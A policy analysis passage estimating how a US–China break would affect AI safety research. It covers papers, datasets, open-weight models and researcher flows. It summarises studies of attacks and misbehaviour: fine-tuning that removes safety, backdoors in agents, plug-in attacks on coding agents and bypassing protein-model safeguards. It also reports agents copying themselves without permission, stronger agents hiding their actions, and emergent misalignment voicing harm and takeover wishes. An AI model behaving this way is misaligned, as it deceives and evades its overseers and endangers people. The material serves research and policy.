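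Access therefore matters much more than co-authorship in this calculation. Losing access to just a third of other Chinese papers would deprive readers of as much as losing every joint paper. In the mildest grade of severance, access (a) should stay close to 1, since American teams' citations of Chinese work held up after 2016.

The 3% input comes from one large conference on AI in general, while the 12% input comes from ETO's database of safety papers. Using the earlier rough estimate that 2% of safety papers are joint, the loss would be 1% if joint papers ended and 11% if all access ended. The 12% is probably too low, and if China's share is now higher, the possible loss is also higher.

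The loss would be larger among influential papers. China had 18% of the most cited tenth of safety papers in ETO's 2018–2023 edition and 16% in the newest one, so 18% is a reasonable ceiling. Joint papers also seem to be more common among highly cited work, making up roughly 9% of the world's highly cited AI papers in 2019. If safety had the same share, ending joint papers would mean losing 4.5% of the most cited work with r at 0.5, three times the figure for all papers. This estimate is very loose because it applies a figure for AI at the peak of US–China collaboration to safety today.

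The formula also overstates some losses. It counts a joint project as lost if the American side drops it, even when the Chinese side finishes it and publishes it openly. It also assumes that nobody outside China would do the work in the missing Chinese papers. Borjas and Doran's results suggest that other researchers might fill part of that gap, particularly on popular topics.

China would lose access to more safety papers than readers elsewhere would. American authors contributed to 30% of all safety papers and 44% of the most cited ones in ETO's 2018–2023 edition, so China could lose access to at most those shares in a complete break with the United States. In the newest edition, the shares are 21% and 30%. In both editions, China's possible loss is about two to two and a half times that of readers outside China. China's loss could be larger if European countries joined the break.

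### Productivity losses outside the formula

All of these estimates assume that researchers outside China would otherwise carry on as before, but the studies of American scientists suggest that they wouldn't. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States published less even when they had no ties to China, so their lost work must include more than the joint papers the formula already covers.

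In Flynn and colleagues' data, about 17% of researchers based in the United States were ethnically Chinese. If ethnically Chinese researchers write the same share of American safety papers, an 8% drop in their output would reduce the number of American safety papers by 1.4% and the world's total by 0.3%. Their share is probably higher in AI. If they write half, the same drop would reduce the American total by 4% and the world's by 0.8%, which is more than half of the estimated loss from ending joint papers.

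Some of this harm has already happened. The tensions began a decade ago, so recent counts of American safety papers cover work by researchers who were already under them. The loss would grow only if conditions deteriorated further. A formal ban might well cause that, since a change in the political climate and a fairly small number of investigations led to a drop of 8%.

Some researchers would move instead of giving up, and the effect would depend on where they went. If a safety researcher left Boston for Toronto, the United States would lose a researcher, but readers outside China would still have access to their work. If the researcher moved to Shanghai instead, Americans could still read their work unless the break reached the third grade. In that case American readers would lose everything the researcher wrote after moving, and a count of today's Chinese papers would not include that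 work.

The loss of students would take longer to show. Flynn and colleagues estimate that US-China tensions kept about 5,760 Chinese science and engineering students out of American doctoral programmes between 2016 and 2019. Those who would have started in 2019 would now be only a few years past their doctorates, so they would not yet have written most of the papers they might have produced in American laboratories.

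## Which technical lines of safety research would stall?

If researchers in China and the United States stopped writing papers together, no line of safety research would stall outside China. Losing all access to Chinese work would do more damage, especially to Chinese-language safety testing, which few groups outside China could replace. It would also slow alignment research that uses labelled data from Peking University. Interpretability research would lose the least.

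### A test for stalling

A line of research stalls if work on it outside China largely stops for several years. This would happen only if Chinese or joint teams do much of the work, few other groups can take it over, and its data or tools are unavailable elsewhere. Otherwise, the line only slows down. Suppose Chinese groups wrote a quarter of the world's papers on defending chatbots against attack. Losing them would slow the research, but groups in Berkeley and Oxford would continue their own work and could pick up the most useful of the missing projects.

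A country's share of papers can't show whether a line of research would stall, because a small share could matter more than a large one if it included the only dataset of its kind.

Even if all access ended, researchers outside China would keep their existing copies of data and tools, so they would mainly lose access to new work. The damage therefore depends on how quickly those copies go out of date.

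### Alignment: Peking University's safety data

Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University produced safety data that other researchers still use widely. In 2023 it released *BeaverTails*, which has 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 different question-answer pairs (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). More than 70 annotators checked the pairs for 14 kinds of harm, from animal abuse to terrorism. They judged each question and answer together, so a dangerous question followed by a refusal could count as safe. They also ranked different answers to the same question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, which gave 361,903 comparisons of each kind.

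The separate rankings made a new training method possible. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. But someone comparing a polite refusal with detailed instructions for making a weapon has to decide whether "better" means more helpful or less dangerous, and not everyone will decide the same way.

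Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used two models instead. A reward model scores how helpful an answer is (R), and a cost model scores how harmful it is (C). The cost model also learns from the annotators' safety labels, so that harmful answers score above zero and harmless ones below it. Training then looks for the most helpful answers whose average cost stays under a limit. In practice, it maximises the average of

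R − λC

where λ is a weight that changes during training. It rises when the model's answers are too harmful on average and falls when they are safe enough.

Suppose the weapon instructions have a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, while the refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. With λ at 0.2, the instructions score 3.4 and the refusal scores 1.4. With λ at 1, the instructions score 1 and the refusal scores 3. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced the two aims as well as the adjustable weight.

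They applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small model that Stanford researchers had built on Meta's LLaMA. The share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. However, the team's own annotators judged the answers, partly on questions the team had designed. Alpaca also gave harmful answers about half the time to begin with, so a modern frontier model would have much less room to improve.

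Researchers still use BeaverTails more than three years later. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) used the dataset's questions and answers for training and the group's reward and cost models for scoring. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a November paper on protecting models from harmful retraining, took its harmful examples and test questions from BeaverTails.

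Researchers also often use the data to test guard models, which screen what a chatbot receives or produces. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the American games company Roblox tested its guard on BeaverTails and on data from Safe RLHF. *FanarGuard* (2025) tested a filter designed for Arabic on the same data. *GLiGuard* (2026) used four datasets to test the screening of answers, two of them from Peking University.

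The group has since introduced a successor to BeaverTails in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025). The new dataset has 265,000 question-answer pairs, sorted into 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity. The website Paper Digest ranks the paper eleventh among the most influential at that year's ACL, a leading language-processing conference. The group's *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applied the method of separate reward and cost models to AI systems that also take images.

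Other groups could replace most of this. The method is public, and the data would not be very expensive to recreate. The annotators for Safe RLHF earned about $7 to $9 an hour. If each label and each comparison in BeaverTails took a minute, the whole set would have taken about 17,600 hours and cost roughly $140,000 at $8 an hour. An American company could easily afford several times that. Similar American datasets already exist, such as Nvidia's Aegis 2.0, which Roblox and *GLiGuard* also used.

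A replacement for BeaverTails might be better. Its annotators agreed on whether a question-answer pair was safe only 81.68% of the time, which *CourtGuard* (2026) gives as one reason why its labels often conflict with other safety policies. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* found that popular subsets of the data shared examples between training and testing, which can make a defence look better than it is. In the *FanarGuard* tests, Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 0.70 on BeaverTails and 0.89 on the Safe RLHF data, so either BeaverTails has harder cases or its labels are less consistent.

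The group has contributed findings as well as data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain why a little further training can undo a model's safety. A language model learns first from an enormous amount of text, then from a much smaller set of alignment examples. The paper argues mathematically that later training disturbs what the model learned from each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the original text were 1,000 times larger than the alignment set, the model would lose its alignment roughly 1,000 times faster than what it learned from the original text. The paper calls this tendency to revert to earlier training "elasticity".

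To test the idea, they trained Llama 2 and Gemma models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe behaviour, followed by 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the most examples of safe behaviour behaved best at first but then deteriorated fastest. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models that had learned from more text. None of the models had more than seven billion parameters, so the effect could be different in frontier models.

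The group also led *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), written with researchers in Britain and the United States. More recently, it led *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, to which two members of Concordia AI contributed, according to AI Safety in China. Surveys like these help newcomers learn a field, but a group in another country could write one from the same published papers.

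Alignment research outside China would slow down without the Peking group but probably not stall, because the existing data would remain useful for some time and other groups could produce more.

### Robustness: protecting models from attack and tampering

Elasticity is a particular problem for open-weight models, because an attacker can retrain one to ignore its safety rules. Several Chinese groups are working on defences. In 2025 a team at South China University of Technology taught a model to answer dangerous requests with harmless but irrelevant text, such as instructions for making coffee when someone asks about a bomb. An attacker who retrains this model also damages its general ability to follow instructions. AI Safety in China reported that a team from Peking and Tsinghua universities tried instead to erase dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that retraining could not restore it.

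Western researchers study the same problem. A team including Princeton researchers was among the first to show that even retraining on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. The only special Chinese data the defences need is BeaverTails, which is commonly used to simulate an attack, and researchers already have copies of it.

Tsinghua's robustness research extends beyond the doctored images its researchers used against Bard and GPT-4V. *MultiTrust* (2024), from a Tsinghua-led team, tests models that handle both images and text. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, Tsinghua researchers have also simulated attacks on groups of AI agents, which are programs that use tools and carry out tasks on their own.

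Agent security began to get much more attention in China in early 2026, when an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly and government agencies issued warnings about it. Tsinghua and the Chinese company Ant Group published a framework for protecting OpenClaw from installation onwards, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported. A team at Tianjin University built AIR, a system that detects when an agent has done something harmful, helps it recover and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. AIR succeeded more than 90% of the time at each stage, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The same issue describes SkillJect, a method of attacking coding agents through their plug-ins, which worked 95% of the time, compared with 11% for a simple attack.

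After a complete cut, outsiders would miss research on new attacks soonest. A new attack matters to everyone who runs the same software, and a Western team that couldn't read about it might find out only when someone used it. Western researchers would keep looking for attacks themselves, but the loss of warning time would be serious.

Chinese groups also work on backdoors. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI planted them in agents that shop online or use software tools. A group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, released BackdoorBench in 2022 to compare attacks and defences under the same conditions. The United States has its own programme, TrojAI, set up by its intelligence services' research agency, and researchers anywhere can plant backdoors in their own models for practice.

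A break might even increase work on backdoors. Two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai have warned that China cannot adequately monitor foreign open-source models for backdoors. American officials could raise the same concern about Chinese models, and both sides would worry more if they lost contact with the developers of each other's models.

### Evaluation: tests in Chinese and in English

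Most safety tests are in English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Of these, 113 were only in English and ten only in Chinese. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one each, and the other 16 combined English with other languages. Chinese groups presumably made most of the ten Chinese datasets.

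Tests in Chinese matter outside China because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Chinese. Translating English tests is an easy way to check this, and one dataset in the review covers 106 languages by machine translation. A translated question can show whether a model will explain how to make a bomb, but not whether it recognises a scam common only in China or Chinese slang for a drug. *XTRUST* (2024) tested models in several languages and found that in some categories, including hallucination and physical health, no model reached an average accuracy of 70%.

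Chinese tests also measure different things. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that tests models, found that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Shanghai AI Lab's FLAMES benchmark, for example, tests for Chinese values such as harmony as well as harmlessness. Researchers in Singapore, Hong Kong or California could write questions in Chinese, but they would find it harder to keep up with what Chinese regulators and users consider harmful.

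This gap may be closing. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its tests. But the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 cover only some of these risks, and in the past it has published results without naming the models. So outsiders' access to Chinese testing is already incomplete.

English-language testing is much easier to replace. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, Harbin Institute of Technology, Beijing Institute of Technology and two Hong Kong universities collected 21,000 questions for *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong et al., 2024), covering 66 categories of harm with at least 200 questions in each. They also generated about 240,000 questions with known attack methods built in, and kept the 5,000 that most often produced unsafe answers from the models they tried.

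Most of the work was automated. Three language models sorted questions into categories, and their choices matched those of human checkers 94.3% of the time. The team also used BeaverTails as part of the data to train MD-Judge, a model that decides whether an answer is safe. Other well-equipped groups could do something similar, and several have. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) used MD-Judge for comparison alongside three other guard models, from Nvidia, Google and Meta.

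*TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of what substitution looks like in practice. It tested 16 language models on six qualities, including truthfulness, safety and fairness. *TrustLDM* (2026), which proposes tests for a newer type of language model, calls it the most extensive evaluation so far, but warns that fixed questions can leak into training data and let developers inflate their scores. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor that generates fresh questions and also tests image models. *TrustLLM*'s first six authors all worked on the successor, whose authors list more than 30 institutions, from Notre Dame and Berkeley to Singapore and Abu Dhabi, none of them in mainland China. A large international team can therefore build such a platform without a mainland partner.

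The clearest joint project is SafeProtein, in which researchers at Peking, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang, Stanford and Princeton tested whether AI models that design proteins will produce dangerous ones. They used 429 known toxins and viral proteins, and got around the models' safeguards in up to 70% of attempts. The United States and China both have plenty of biologists and AI researchers, so either could continue this work alone, but assembling another team with the right mix of skills might take time.

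Chinese groups have also moved quickly into testing agents. In 2025 Shanghai AI Lab tested whether agents would copy themselves without permission when a system was overloaded or short of resources, and more than half of the 21 models showed some tendency to. In 2026 the lab released AgentDoG, a guard for agents that also tries to explain what went wrong, and 500 recorded agent interactions for testing such guards. Fudan University's AutoControl Arena builds test environments automatically. In those tests, weaker agents mostly caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones sometimes hid what they were doing.

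New tests like these are more useful than old ones because models change quickly. PACEbench, a test of hacking ability by Shanghai AI Lab and two partners, found in 2025 that none of seven models could get past real cyber defences. That result is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. If access ended, outsiders' existing copies of Chinese tests would lose their usefulness faster than the labelled data in BeaverTails.

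### Interpretability: few tools that others lack

The best-known Chinese interpretability tool is probably Llama Scope, which a group at Fudan University released in 2024. It is a set of 256 sparse autoencoders for a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can recognise, such as a topic or a writing style. Training one for every part of a model takes a lot of computing power, so a ready-made set is useful to university groups. But Google had already released a similar set for its Gemma models, and American companies have the computing power to make more.

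Chinese researchers have since used such tools for safety. Safe-SAIL (2025), from Renmin University, Zhejiang University and Alibaba, uses sparse autoencoders to find features linked to particular risks. In two papers from March 2026, researchers at Shanghai AI Lab looked inside models for the origins of moral indifference, and a team from Peking University and partner institutions looked for safety mechanisms that further training had suppressed. In one joint paper, researchers at Hangzhou Dianzi University and Case Western Reserve University in Ohio studied how a model's internal representation of truth changes when someone instructs the model to deceive.

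Interpretability research may no longer be as scarce in China as Concordia AI found in 2024, but it is still the line least likely to stall if collaboration ended. It needs an open-weight model and computing power, and researchers outside China can get both without Chinese help.

### What would continue inside American companies

A break with Chinese universities would barely affect the safety work that American companies do on their own unreleased or closed models. Only the company has the model's parameters, so outside researchers, Chinese or American, can't study its internal workings directly.

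Companies also rely heavily on private tests. Röttger and colleagues looked at 29 leading models released up to July 2024. Developers reported safety results for 16 of them, and for 11 of those they used their own undisclosed data. For three of the 11, Meta's Llama 3, Microsoft's Phi 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2, they reported only results from that data. These figures are more than two years old, but developers still have a reason to keep tests private, because a public test is easier to train for.

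The companies would still lose something if all access ended, because their researchers read Chinese papers and use Chinese data, as Roblox did with BeaverTails. Companies with large budgets can replace those inputs more easily than university groups can.

### Is most Chinese work incremental?

A sceptic could argue, with some evidence, that little of this would be missed, because Chinese groups mostly make small improvements to Western ideas. Most of the questions in BeaverTails came from data released by Anthropic, and SALAD-Bench combined existing question sets with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In Röttger's review, Tsinghua contributed to four datasets and Stanford to 15. The five open datasets that developers used most often in the 29 model releases all came from American or British groups.

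Chinese research looks stronger when measured by citations. Going by ETO's newest shares, about 13% of Chinese safety papers and 14% of American ones are in the most cited tenth. The gap would probably be much larger if Chinese work were mostly trivial. But highly cited Chinese AI papers get most of their citations from within China, so these figures may overstate how important Chinese safety papers are elsewhere.

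Reuse is a more direct measure of what outsiders would lose. Recent papers that use BeaverTails show that some Chinese work is valuable to others, but nearly all the reused work described here comes from a single group. Concordia AI's database had more than 700 Chinese safety papers by November 2025, and most of them have surely had much less influence.

But the same is true of Western work. Developers used only 14 open safety datasets across the 29 releases, and six of those only once. Some of the 144 datasets came out too late for those models, but many others, most of them in English, went unused. In any field, a few papers normally attract most of the attention.

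Concordia AI found that in 2024, eight of the 11 key safety groups it identified had a leading researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or ranked among the top 2% of scientists in their field. These honours cover all of a researcher's work, so they are only weak evidence that the safety papers are original.

Most Chinese safety papers would probably not be missed individually, so the loss from a break would depend on the few that other researchers build on. If Yang's group and Shanghai AI Lab stopped releasing their data and models, that could do more harm than losing several hundred ordinary papers.

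### Ranking the lines by exposure

The table ranks the lines of research from most exposed (1) to least exposed (5) under each grade of severance, from the point of view of researchers outside China. It lists evaluation in Chinese separately from other evaluation because their prospects differ so much. The ranks are rough judgements, and the differences in the first column are very small.

| Line of research | Joint papers end | Shared conferences and movement also end | All access ends | Likely result if all access ends |
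|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation in Chinese | 5 | 2 | 1 | Comes close to stalling |
| Alignment | 2 | 3 | 2 | Slows while others build new datasets |
| Robustness | 4 | 1 | 3 | Continues, with less warning of new attacks |
| Other evaluation | 1 | 4 | 4 | Continues with other tests |
| Interpretability | 3 | 5 | 5 | Continues almost unchanged |

If only joint papers ended, most of the work described here would survive. Chinese institutions produced BeaverTails, Safe RLHF, SALAD-Bench and AgentDoG without an American partner. English-language evaluation ranks first because projects like SafeProtein combine specialists from both countries. Chinese-language evaluation ranks last because Chinese groups can do it alone and publish the results for everyone else.

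Robustness research would suffer most if researchers also stopped meeting and moving between countries. China's share of the work is probably large, and a defence is only convincing after people who didn't design it have tried to break it. Conferences are a good place to find those people. Chinese-language evaluation would also become more fragile, because fewer researchers who grew up in China would be abroad to write good tests.

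If all access ended, evaluation in Chinese would come closest to meeting the full test for stalling. Chinese groups do much of it, few outsiders know current Chinese rules and usage well enough to take it over, and up-to-date test questions would be hard to get elsewhere. Researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and the Chinese diaspora could continue a smaller version, particularly for dangers such as weapons, where the right answer doesn't depend on Chinese law.

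## How far does safety research rely on researchers and models from the other country?

American safety researchers depend on China in two ways that counts of joint papers don't show. They run experiments on Chinese open-weight models, and many of the leading AI researchers in the United States earned their first degree in China. The models could be replaced fairly easily, because the best American open-weight model is only about three months behind the best Chinese one. The people would be much harder to replace, though it would take years for an end to collaboration to reduce their number.

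### Why some experiments need open weights

Companies usually offer their best models over the internet, where users send text and get text back while the model stays on the company's computers. This is enough for many safety tests, such as checking whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. But interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes between the question and the answer. To record those numbers, or to change them and see what happens to the answer, they have to run the model themselves, which requires its weights (the trained parameters).

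Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, is a partial exception. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its closed models through its service. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that customers can't save copies of the model partway through. They wanted these copies so they could find out when during training a model starts to misbehave. They saved a copy every five steps with open models, but with GPT-4o they could only slow the training down and look at the end result.

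### How often researchers use the other country's models

WIRED's count of NeurIPS 2025 papers gives some idea of how often researchers use models from the other country. Meta's Llama models were involved in 106 papers from Chinese institutions, and Alibaba's Qwen models in 63 papers with US authors. These add up to 169, compared with 141 joint US-Chinese papers at the conference. Some papers may be counted in both totals, since a joint paper that uses Qwen also has US authors. WIRED's figures cover only one model family from each country, so they leave out DeepSeek, Google's Gemma and others.

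The figures are for AI in general, and the share among safety papers could be higher or lower. They are also getting old, since they come from papers submitted in spring 2025, and Qwen had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026.

Chinese researchers used Llama more often than American researchers used Qwen, but losing Llama would probably hurt their research less today, because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese.

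### Emergent misalignment: would another model have served?

Research on emergent misalignment is a good test of how much Chinese models contribute. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model's answers to questions unrelated to code then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. The result worried researchers because companies often fine-tune models for narrow purposes.

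The discovery of emergent misalignment didn't depend on a Chinese model, and neither did one of the main attempts to explain it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal activity before and after training. Of 2.1 million features, the one that most strongly influenced the misbehaviour was a feature they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions behave better. They could do this because they worked at OpenAI and had GPT-4o's weights.

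Researchers outside China needed open models, and several chose Qwen, a Chinese model family. Schreiber and Goldstein report that in a 2025 study, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on medical data and got misaligned answers about 42% of the time.

Schreiber and Goldstein compared GPT-4o with 12 open models from the two countries. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code, and ran the experiment twice with the open models. Then they had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training on insecure code.

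Only two of the open models, the Chinese DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Their size is a more likely reason than their origin. The effect generally grew with the number of parameters, and every open model in the study with more than 200 billion was Chinese. The largest American open model had 120 billion. GPT-4o, an American model with an estimated 200 billion, showed the effect clearly. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Schreiber and Goldstein didn't test, might therefore have worked just as well.

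The choice of model mattered much less with other training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, including small American ones. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment spreads more easily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. For example, a model that has learned to tutor badly in medicine will also tutor badly in finance. The experiments mainly used Qwen2.5-14B, but results from smaller Llama and OLMo models supported the main findings. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

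*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relied more heavily on Chinese models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models on insecure code, and all four became less aligned. Without Qwen, they would have had only two closed models, both from OpenAI.

So Americans could have discovered emergent misalignment without Chinese models and done most of the later work on Llama or OLMo. The tests on very large open models would have been the hardest to replace, because they had few alternatives to Chinese ones.

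Researchers can't find out whether a Chinese model is safe by testing a substitute such as Llama. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups build products on Qwen and on Kimi, a model family from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Microsoft has offered DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud customers, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation amid intensifying competition?* (2026).

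### Results that may hold for only one family

Relying on Qwen also has a drawback, because findings about it may not apply to most other models. In the best-known example, from research on reasoning, *Spurious Rewards* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B to solve maths problems. Normally a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. With random rewards instead, the model's score on a standard test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Llama and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse with random rewards.

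One possible explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct 54.6% of the test, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's developers acknowledged possible contamination. Another is that almost any training brought out Qwen's existing, useful habit of reasoning in computer code.

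The effect may not be unique to Qwen, though. Some researchers have since found gains from random rewards in other model families. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that, for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the effects of random rewards differed greatly depending on whether the input included an instruction to solve a maths problem. Researchers still dispute the explanation.

A safety researcher who tested a defence only on Qwen could be misled in the same way. This makes Chinese models somewhat less valuable to Americans whose main concern is GPT, Claude or Gemini. But it also makes comparing several model families more useful, since comparison with Llama and OLMo suggested that Qwen was unusual. If collaboration ended, American researchers would keep much of this variety, because they would still have open models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and the Allen Institute.

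### Three months further behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly three months more. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026, so Raschka's figure for Kimi is not unusual.

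If American researchers lost access to Chinese models, their best open model would be about six months behind the frontier instead of three. For much safety research, this would hardly matter. Askin and colleagues used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in a 2026 paper, and these are far weaker than Kimi or Ergo. The loss would matter more to people studying behaviour that only the newest models show.

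The American position also depends on whether a few companies keep releasing weights. Amazon released Ergo's weights only two days before Raschka's calculation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a major US laboratory that returned to open weights only that summer. If such companies stopped, the gap would widen.

Only the third grade of severance would cut off access to new Chinese models. Researchers could still run copies they had already downloaded, because a set of weights is a file that runs without any contact with the company that made it.

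But the file stays the same while newer models improve. By Raschka's method, a model's lag grows by one day every day, so Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November to 93 days behind on 3 December. After another year without new Chinese releases, it would be 458 days behind, or about 15 months.

American researchers would probably have switched to a newer model well before then. A closed model reached Kimi's score around 1 September 2026. If American open models keep appearing about 175 days after closed models reach the same level, as Ergo did, one should match Kimi by late February 2027. It could take longer, because companies release models irregularly. Still, the lasting harm would come from the extra three months' delay rather than from old files becoming outdated.

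The effect on research also depends on which government imposes the break. If China restricted exports of its models, researchers abroad could still use the copies they already had, but an American ban on using Chinese models could make it illegal to run even those. Washington debated some form of ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. That autumn the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems, People's Daily Online reported. That order doesn't stop universities from running DeepSeek, but a similar condition on federal research grants could.

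### Researchers who trained in China

Kimi, Moonshot AI's model, exists partly because researchers move between countries. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China. He was an exception among the 100 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 87 of whom stayed at US institutions. By 2025, 41 of those 87 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

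In the larger 2019 sample from which those 100 came, 27% of the researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China, almost as many as the 31% who had taken it in the United States. (Such studies use the first degree as a rough guide to where people come from.)

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, has more recent figures. They traced the careers of more than 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors and compared the results with those of the study's 2022 edition.

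| Leading AI researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a first degree from China, work in China | 57% | 69% |

More Chinese graduates now stay at home, yet among researchers working in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points. Both can be true because China trains a growing share of all leading researchers. Chinese graduates working abroad made up about 20% of all leading researchers in 2022 (43% of 46%) and about 18% in 2025 (31% of 57%). The share of all leading researchers working in the United States fell much faster, so Chinese graduates became a larger part of the US group.

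These figures also show that the United States relies on Chinese graduates for at most about half of its researchers. If every Chinese graduate abroad worked there, they would make up 18 of every 34 researchers. The true share is lower because some work in Singapore, Britain and elsewhere.

The share of researchers with ties to China varies widely between companies. *The Economist* found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, according to a leaked list cited in the same article.

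Some of the change since 2022 may be due to a change in method. The earlier edition used a small random sample, while the new one covers the 40% of authors whose full career histories Ma and Yang could trace. Sheehan and Zhuang give slightly different figures for 2022, 42% in the United States and 28% in China, which would make the American decline smaller. If American companies are publishing less of their research, they would also have fewer authors at NeurIPS, even if they employed as many good researchers as before.

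China now seems to rely less on the United States to train its AI researchers. The Hoover Institution studied the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that over half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States returned to China.

US visa policy could further increase China's share of elite AI talent. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers need to work in the United States. Meanwhile, Chinese AI companies are giving their engineers shares to keep them.

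### What is known about safety researchers

None of these studies separates safety researchers from the rest. Someone should be able to do this by picking out NeurIPS authors with safety papers and looking up the careers they report on OpenReview, the conference's submission site.

For now, the figures for AI in general are the best guide, though a weak one. Safety makes up a smaller part of AI research in China than in the United States, so students who trained in China may be less likely to choose it. But if the 2019 figure for AI also held for safety, 27% of leading safety researchers in the United States would have trained in China. Only about a tenth of American safety papers have a co-author in China. The United States may therefore depend more on researchers who have already moved from China than on co-authors who are still there.

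The second grade of severance would stop new arrivals but would not remove researchers already in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang's group lost 13 of its 100 members in six years. At that rate, ignoring retirement, half of such a group would still be there after about 30 years.

The lack of new arrivals would matter sooner because the field is growing so fast. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in 2025. If the field keeps growing, most of the safety researchers American laboratories will want in ten years have not yet started their careers. Those laboratories would have to find them without recruiting from China, where 57% of today's leading AI researchers earned their first degree.

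## Which safety work needs both countries?

Three kinds of safety work need both China and the United States: checking that each side keeps an agreement, testing models in ways that both accept, and deciding which AI incidents to report to each other. Either country could do its own version of each, but it would be of little use if the other didn't trust or adopt it. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by mid-November they had not said publicly which incidents would count.

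### Checking that the other side keeps its word

Suppose the two governments agreed to limit the computing power used to train any one model. Each country would first declare its large data centres and the chips in them. Devices attached to the chips would then record how much computing each training run used. Inspectors from the other country would compare the records with the declarations and look for signs of tampering.

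*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as confirming or refuting a claim that someone has already made about a system. For example, checking a company's claim that its model learned from a particular dataset counts as verification, but finding out what data a model learned from does not.

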